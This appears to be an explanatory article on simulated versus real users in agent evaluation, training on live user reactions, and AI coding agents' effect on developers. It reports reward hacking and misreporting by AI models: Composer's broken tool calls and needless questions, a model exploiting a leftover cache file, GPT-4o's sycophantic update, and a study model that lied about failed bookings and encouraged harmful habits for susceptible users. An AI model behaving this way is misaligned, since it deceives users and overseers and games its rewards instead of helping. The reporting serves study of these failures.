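- Information pattern covers how many details, such as order numbers, a message contains and how much the customer writes in the first two messages.
- Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
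- Reaction to errors covers emotional words, accusations and changes of plan.

For each feature, Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator's average, M, with the average for people, H, using a formula called the Dice coefficient:

similarity = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

Polite words appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, so the similarity is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 ≈ 47.6. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's total and 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of 6.7. Because the formula depends on the ratio between the two percentages, rare behaviour can matter as much as common behaviour. For example, if people ask for clarification in 0.8% of messages and a simulator never does, the similarity is zero.

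A fifth measure compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at five levels of task difficulty, then averages the sizes of the differences. Suppose there are equally many easy and hard tasks, and the agent completes 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones with a simulator, but 80% and 60% with people. The overall rate is 70% in both cases, but the average difference is 10 percentage points. The sixth measure is how closely a model's ratings of the conversations match people's.

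The User-Sim Index is the average of the six scores, with the last two differences subtracted from 100. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, it is

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

When Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of people with each other, the index was 92.7.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
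| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 87.5 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

The last two are small models trained specifically to imitate users. More capable general models did not reliably score higher either. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, about ten points below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

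### Polite customers who tell the agent everything

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns.

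In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right number and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip.

The word counts support the claim about politeness better than the claim that simulators seldom object to errors, because the program counted accusations and changes of plan in all messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their examples do not show how often the pattern occurs.

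Asking a simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, show doubt and push back. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but its share of hesitant messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Why agents succeed more often with simulators

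The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues call the simulated customers an "easy mode" because these customers volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never get properly frustrated.

A later paper, *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), casts doubt on part of this explanation. Seven models played the customer with the same GPT-5.5 agent in 375 τ-bench-style tasks, and the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which their instructions forbade. This saved the agent about one tool call in successful conversations, but the agent's success rate was on average 4 percentage points lower when it happened. Early disclosure therefore probably explains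 little of the 14-point gap between people and the most favourable simulators.

People's own mistakes may explain more. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some of the people's mistakes may come from the role-play, since a participant can forget an item listed in the instruction, while a real customer already knows what they want to return.

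Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had not followed their instructions well enough, so the most careless role-play should not have affected their results. But in a check of 51 conversations, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so it may also have removed some ordinary human behaviour.

Phan and colleagues report a larger gap for a GPT-5.5 agent, which also calls for some caution. Their success rate with real users, 63.6%, is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of their gap comes from comparing a newer agent with an older one.

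### A second study with people

Seshadri and colleagues ran their own human study with GPT-4o as the agent and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran every shop task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successes to five. The agent therefore averaged 50% on these 18 tasks with simulated customers. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, a much smaller drop than in the other study.

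The errors also went in both directions. On tasks the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Some of this probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task one time in five has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so new runs with the same simulator would also have produced some successes on the tasks it had always failed. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

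The study confirms that simulated customers are too polite. Polite words appeared in 39% of their messages and 20% of people's. It also shows that simulations have no single human success rate to match. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were further from the second group's.

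### When the customer and the database disagree

Participants in a study by Zhou and colleagues were about as likely to say the agent had completed their task whether or not it passed the automatic check. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and 67% of those that passed. In the other 33% of passing conversations, they reported failure or only partial success.

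Correct refusals account for some of this disagreement. When participants reported that a policy had ruled out their request and that the agent had explained this clearly, the conversation passed the check 81% of the time. Participants can also be wrong. A participant playing Mei Davis would not notice a refund sent to the wrong card, but the database would record it. It would not record whether the agent was tiresome to deal with. Other researchers have also found faults in some of the tasks and checks. For these reasons, the weak relation does not mean that participants were usually right.

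Asking a language model to rate the agent introduces a different error. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did, on a scale from 0 to 2. It was slightly stricter than participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Real customers instead of paid ones

The participants in both studies were also playing customers. The researchers paid them to take part, and they had no order to return and no money at stake. Zhou and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. The score of 92.7 therefore measures how consistently such people play customers, and real customers might score lower when compared with them.

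In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 87,677 real customer support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers then compared real and generated conversations without knowing which was which. Real conversations averaged 1111 for realism on the rating scale used for chess players. Those generated by the best small model averaged 1103, and those by GPT-4o-mini, which was given only instructions, averaged 845.

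A program trained to tell the best model's conversations from real ones was still right 97.7% of the time, so the conversations differed in ways the volunteers missed. The support staff in the original chats were people, and each model wrote both sides of its conversations. The study therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate a customer convincingly, but not that it reacts to an AI agent as a real customer would.

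### Can a poor imitation be a good training partner?

UserLM-8B was trained on real chat conversations, much like the fine-tuned simulator of Suh and colleagues, which produced the assistant that people preferred. Yet UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index, well below many models that are only prompted to act as customers.

Size explains little of this. Suh and colleagues' main simulator had 14 billion weights and UserLM has 8 billion, but Qwen2.5-7B is smaller than either and scored 69.5.

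The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. A τ-bench customer must follow an instruction with exact details and several conditions, whereas Suh and colleagues gave their simulator only a general purpose, such as rewriting a text more concisely. UserLM sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Its messages also contained an average of 4.8 order numbers and similar details, compared with 2.6 in people's messages. Agents succeeded less often with each of the four specially trained simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions.

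*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators in conversations about coding and writing and found a very different order. A language model described how each user behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers scored how differently real and simulated users were spread over the clusters, with 0 meaning an identical spread.

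| Users compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |

HumanLM-opinion came last of 31 in τ-bench but nearly matched the best simulator in coding. UserLM-8B was the closest to real users in writing, but it had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. All the simulators were still far from real users, so the gap is not limited to customer service.

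Mehri and colleagues also used a different kind of measure, which compares clusters. Suppose half of all people write 5 words per message and the other half write 35. A simulator that always writes 20 words gets a perfect score for average length from the Dice formula, although it resembles nobody. Comparing clusters can reveal this mismatch. Because the two studies differed in both task and measure, they cannot show how much each of these changes contributed to the new order.

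Phan and colleagues' results suggest that training on human conversations does not have to weaken a simulated customer. After that training, their simulator, a model with 9 billion weights, practised playing set roles, such as customers who kept changing their requirements or would not answer clarifying questions. It scored higher on the User-Sim Index than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also trained better agents than GPT-5.5 did, although the agents were tested with other simulators rather than people. In this case, the simulator that more closely resembled people was also more useful for training.

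There is also no reason to expect the index to predict exactly how useful a simulator is for training. A simulator loses points for using too many dashes, which probably makes little difference to what an assistant learns from it. It also loses points for rating conversations differently from people, which doesn't matter if separate models score the conversations in training, as in Suh and colleagues' study. A direct test would be to train several customer-service agents, each with a simulator that has a different index score, and then try them with people. Suh and colleagues leave tasks like τ-bench to future work.

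### Faults that an average can hide

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the measures by planting ten faults in simulated users. The faults included approving broken work, pursuing a different goal and favouring one agent. Three sets of measures detected five or six faults each, but the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. A user with the wrong goal can still write messages of the usual length and politeness.

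The comparison was somewhat unfair to the index, because it had a single combined score, while the other sets passed if any one of their measures detected the fault. The tasks also differed, since users were making things such as apps and games with an agent. The researchers' set of measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed it with such faults in mind.

They then used six simulators to rank nine agents and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The simulator that was best at this put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, while the one whose users as a group behaved most like real people got only 26 right. Phan and colleagues' simulator came last overall in this setting.

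One of the planted faults made simulated users look more realistic. The ordinary simulator's conversations ran longer than those of real people, and the fault brought their length closer to the human average by making the simulated users leave before they had checked the work.

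## Training on the reactions of live users

A company with a popular product can train its model on what real users do instead of simulating them. Cursor has done this with its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. It is probably the closest to joint training of any method that companies have described publicly, because the model learns from people while they learn to work with it.

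Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions. Jackson and colleagues train on live use as well because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

### A new version every five hours

Each cycle of the live training has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer, and the editor records how users respond.
2. Cursor's software collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
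3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to raise the expected reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version through automatic tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work.
5. If the tests show no significant drop in quality, Cursor releases the new version.

A cycle takes about five hours, so users may work with several versions in one day.

Jackson and colleagues do not give Composer's reward formula, but Cursor had already used the method on a simpler product and explained that one in more detail. Tab is a model that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, then

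expected reward for showing it = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming users worked in the editor as often as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions users did not want.

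### Why the data have to be fresh

The method relies on a formula called the policy gradient:

gradient of the average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log π(action | situation))

Here π(action | situation) is the probability that the model takes an action in a given situation. The formula averages over actions that the current model takes, so it needs data from that model, called on-policy data. Data collected before an update show how to improve the old model, which Cursor no longer serves.

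Suppose Tab at first suggests renaming a variable only in clear cases, and users accept 60% of these suggestions. The expected reward is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, so training makes Tab suggest renames more often. The new version also suggests them in doubtful cases, where users accept only 10% and the expected reward is −0.15. The old data contain hardly any doubtful cases, so further training on the old data would keep making renames more common. Only users' reactions to the new version would show that it suggests renames too often.

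Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next step. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in that time.

Meta has measured how much fresh data can matter. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained two copies of one model to continue real conversations, one using conversations with the latest version and the other using conversations with earlier versions. They then compared the copies in an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users. The copy trained on recent conversations scored 10.6% higher on how much active users engaged and 1.6% higher on how regularly people engaged.

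The models that supply rewards also go out of date. Meta trained one on paid annotators' choices up to September 2024. In annotators' chats with the characters over the next three months, it correctly predicted which of two replies they would prefer only 50% to 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

### Small gains for Composer's users

Cursor A/B tested its live training on Composer 1.5. With the new version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

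If these are relative changes, they are modest. If users had kept 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82, and 100 dissatisfied messages would fall to 97. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error, or say whether the same reactions were used as rewards in training. If they were, the test shows that the method can raise the reward it trains on with real users, which is weaker evidence that Composer became more useful. A kept edit also doesn't show that the programmer finished sooner.

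### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer also learned two ways to protect its reward without helping users. The first was to make a broken tool call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had incorrectly called one of its tools for reading files and running commands, so these failures never counted against it.

Suppose success has a reward of 1, failure has a reward of −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task one time in five. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call always gets 0. Broken calls were discarded, so training could not reinforce them directly. But each penalty for an honest failure makes honest attempts less likely and everything else, including broken calls, more likely, which probably explains why broken calls became more common. Cursor fixed the problem by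 counting them as negative examples.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking more and more often. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

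Jackson and colleagues do not describe the new reward, but a small example shows how changing a reward can affect when a model should ask questions. Suppose the model gets 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user removes and 0 for a question. Its expected reward is then higher if it asks whenever the user is less than 50% likely to keep the edit. If a question instead gets −0.4, asking is better only when that chance is below 30%.

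Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. That is plausible for hacks that annoy people. But Cursor caught one such hack, the needless questions, by monitoring how often Composer edited code, rather than relying on the reward or on complaints.

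### Longer tasks bring fewer reactions

In early 2026, most exchanges with Composer were short, and users usually reacted to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user only every few hours. A programmer who responds every ten minutes gives 48 reactions in an eight-hour day, but one who checks an agent's work every four hours gives two. Each of those two reactions should be more informative, because the user is judging a finished result.

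The delay in feedback is also a problem. If an agent works for six hours and Cursor releases a new version every five, the user judges the work after Cursor has replaced the version that began it. That judgment also covers a huge number of decisions. Cursor noted in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) that a single attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that one reward at the end gives little information about which step went wrong.

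Cursor addresses this by inserting a hint at the point of the mistake. Suppose the model calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error message and then finishes the task anyway. The error barely affects the final reward. Cursor adds a reminder of the available tools just before the bad call and records how this changes the model's probabilities for its next action. Cursor then trains the model, without the reminder, towards those probabilities for that step. This works when somebody can identify the mistake, which is easier for a missing tool than for a design the user later regrets.

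Most of Composer's training still takes place without live users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in close imitations of Cursor sessions. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and the announcement doesn't mention live reactions. Models can also find reward hacks in simulated tasks. In one kind of task, Cursor deletes a feature from a program and the model has to write it again. Composer 2.5 once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how the deleted function had been declared. That would be useful in a real project, but in training it let the model skip part of the exercise.

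### What Cursor tells its users

Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company may store users' code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them if a setting called Privacy Mode is off. Cursor promises not to train on customer data when the setting is on. The overview does not mention that the model may change several times a day or explain which actions count as approval.

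According to Cursor's help page *Privacy and data*, Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can prevent members from switching it off. Other users can turn it on in the settings. The live training therefore probably uses more data from people working alone than from people in companies, whose needs may differ.

Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it and that the two companies would build models together. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers noticed a potential problem while Cursor was developing Grok Bot, a personal agent. According to Cursor's help page, Grok Bot handles data separately from the editor, so users cannot assume that Privacy Mode covers it.

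### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Programmers have reason to object to a broken tool call, but people often like flattery. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

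OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

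An invented example shows how a second reward can reverse the result of the first. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give a thumbs-up to 50% of honest replies and 90% of flattering ones. The total reward is

main reward + w × chance of a thumbs-up

where w is the weight given to ratings. With w = 0.2, honesty wins by 0.90 to 0.78. With w = 1, flattery wins by 1.5 to 1.3. The order changes at w = 0.5, although neither the users nor the main reward have changed.

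OpenAI said its assessment was early, and it did not report an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI's accounts do not show how much of it they caused.

The company's tests missed the problem. Its automatic tests generally gave good results, but none of the ones required before a release measured flattery. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, but such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval would be likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released it.

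Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. It promised to rely more on users' long-term satisfaction in training.

### Optimising for hearts

Meta ran a controlled experiment that shows more clearly how using people's reactions as a reward can affect a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users can add to replies from Meta's chatbot. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three otherwise identical chatbots, each with a different weight on that prediction in its reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety were the same for all three.

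| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28% increase means about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The smaller increase, about 97 per million, was barely statistically significant with a million prompts in each group. Few companies could collect enough reactions to measure effects this small.

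People often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye unprompted, sometimes in every reply. Both chatbots trained for hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. Across ten earlier models, the predicted rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate, but hearts were a poor measure of whether the chatbot had helped.

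Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up reactions. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to the question that made it possible, so a model trained to predict these reactions scored long answers above questions. Neither this reward nor Cursor's depended on whether the user needed to be asked. Cursor's had made questions too common because it didn't penalize them, while training on the reactions of Meta's users would make them too rare.

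Nie and colleagues therefore used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples, and based the direct reward on annotators' preferences. That reward could fail too. For version 12, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%, but active users engaged 2.9% less. A reward model trained on Meta's internal conversations had scored the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Meta now treats disagreement between the two models as a warning and tries to keep the first model's figure below 65%.

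### Training on users who reward bad advice

One experiment gives some idea of how far a model might go to please its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to rate a model's replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, they trained the model to produce more replies like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones, then used the new version in the next round.

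In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

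In another setting, people described a harmful habit they were tempted to pursue. Most preferred sound advice, but 2% approved when the model encouraged the habit. The model learned to encourage only those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

The arithmetic shows why training finds this strategy. Suppose each user gives a reply they like a thumbs-up 90% of the time and any other reply 20% of the time. Sound advice for everybody earns

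0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.886

while giving each group what it likes earns 0.9. The gain is tiny, but training increases any behaviour that raises the average if the model can tell the groups apart. A model uses the same ability when it learns from a few rounds of play that its partner prefers a different lever.

In some runs, safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, but even then they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and offensive language. Those tests consist of general questions, which are unlikely to trigger behaviour that the model shows only to a few users.

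All the users in the experiment were simulated. Williams and colleagues designed some of them to reward harmful replies, and they describe one of the settings as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them. Events at OpenAI suggest that ordinary users do reward flattery, but they don't show that a deployed model has targeted vulnerable people in this way.

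*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how a small bias in ratings can turn into more flattery. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human ratings. For a small amount of training, the effect can be written as

change in agreement ≈ s × p × (1 − p) × gap

Here p is the share of replies that already agree with the user's belief, s is the strength of training, and the gap is how much more reward agreeing replies earn on average. If p is 0.4, the gap is 0.5 and s is 0.2, agreement rises by about 2.4 percentage points. The paper reports that such gaps were common in its experiments and led to drift in every configuration. It proposes subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to keep agreement from rising. A developer would still need to distinguish flattery from agreement with a user who is right.

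### People learn too, but nobody guides their side

These systems meet half of the definition of joint training, because the model learns from people's reactions. People presumably learn as well. A programmer who uses Composer every day learns how to phrase requests and which edits to check. But Cursor, OpenAI and Meta do not report measuring how users change from one version to the next, and their training does nothing to help users learn.

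Each programmer also has little effect on the next version of the model, because Cursor combines many users' reactions. Programmers who turn on Privacy Mode adapt to a model that isn't trained on their reactions at all. In Madduri's experiment with muscle signals, people tracked a target less well when the decoder changed quickly. It is unknown whether programmers can keep up with several new versions of Composer a day, although each update may be too small to notice.

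A more serious problem is that the reward depends on what users do, so a model can increase its reward by changing how they behave. Suppose 10% of Composer's edits are faulty, and programmers review 80% of all edits and remove every fault they find. They keep 92% of the edits. If a new version describes its work so confidently that programmers review only 60%, they keep 94%. Edits now stay in the code 2.2% more often, an increase almost as large as the one Cursor measured, but the edits are no better and more faults remain in the code. Nothing suggests that this happened with Composer. To rule it out, Cursor could have engineers inspect a random sample of the edits users kept.

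Longer tests would help in some cases. Meta's A/B tests lasted a week, which may be too short for people to tire of flattery. But OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction would also give a model more time to change what satisfies people. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

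Some researchers are working on personal assistants that learn from their own users. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains such agents on the user's corrections, repeated requests and explicit feedback. But a user normally judges only one attempt at each task, so the agent may never try a better approach. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model make further attempts in an isolated copy of the task. The model scores these attempts itself, using the user's one judgement as a reference point. This improved two small models in experiments.

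An assistant with separate weights for each user could come much closer to joint training than Composer does. It could also learn which kind of flattery works on each person, and Williams and colleagues expect the problems they found to be worse in models trained for individual users.

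## Software developers working beside coding agents

Composer is trained mostly on tasks it completes alone, and the same is probably true of most coding agents. Developers then use these agents in work that involves colleagues, reviewers and half-formed plans, where an agent that is very good at solo tasks can still be awkward to work with.

### Tasks a program can check

Coding suits solitary training because a program can check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before somebody fixed it. It writes a change, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. In training on such tasks, the reward can be as simple as

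reward = 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0

Nobody has to read the code, so a trainer can copy, restart and repeat the task at will. Sebastian Raschka reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, collected more than 30 million attempts at various tasks while training its model Inkling with reinforcement learning.

Turning real work into a checkable task also removes the other people involved. As OpenAI points out, contributors to open-source projects wrote these problem descriptions and changes for each other, often during long discussions. Contributors could ask when they were unsure what the project wanted, but an agent in training usually can't, and some tests accept only the particular solution the contributors settled on.

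Tests also miss much of what matters to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the changes had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

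Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

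The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Later models also did better, and most of the gain from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which suggests that better training can close some of the gap.

### A slowdown that developers did not notice

In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of AI tools in developers' ordinary work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

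The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems by themselves, but that success did not carry over to the developers' work in the trial. The developers also knew their code unusually well, which left less for an assistant to add. The tools are long out of date, but the trial still gives a reason to distrust developers' impressions of their own speed.

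### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues report the raw results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) but consider them unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
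| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was selection. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

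A few such omissions can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one like the task just described. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the trial measures no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept tasks without AI. Some developers left such tasks unfinished, and one completed none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long the original task had taken.

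The choice of tasks affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large open-ended ones. Leaving these out may have made the 2025 slowdown look worse than it was across all of that person's work.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The overall speed-up in the second trial was about 6%, and the correction raises it to about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect, so the 20% figure shows how much selection could matter and is not a best estimate. Becker and colleagues think it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but they call their data very weak evidence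 for the size of the change.

### Measuring without a group that works alone

METR's newest experiment avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, all participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

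Participants in the pilot could not hold back a task, and none had to work without AI. But the pilot compares two models, so Fable 5's advantage over unaided work is 1.8 times Opus 4.6's, which METR did not measure. A program can also measure the task's result in seconds, and agents practise that kind of work in training. METR's trials therefore show that newer models help more on at least one such task, but they do not yet give a reliable figure for how much time current agents save in ordinary development.

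Epoch AI, a research group, studied changes to the public code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor did more work than an experienced developer could do in 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated how long the work would take without AI, and the contributors may be much better than average at using a coding agent because they work on one.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 companies and about 700,000 workers to compare companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted agents, their developers added 30% more code, and the number of pull requests (changes submitted for review) rose by 23%.

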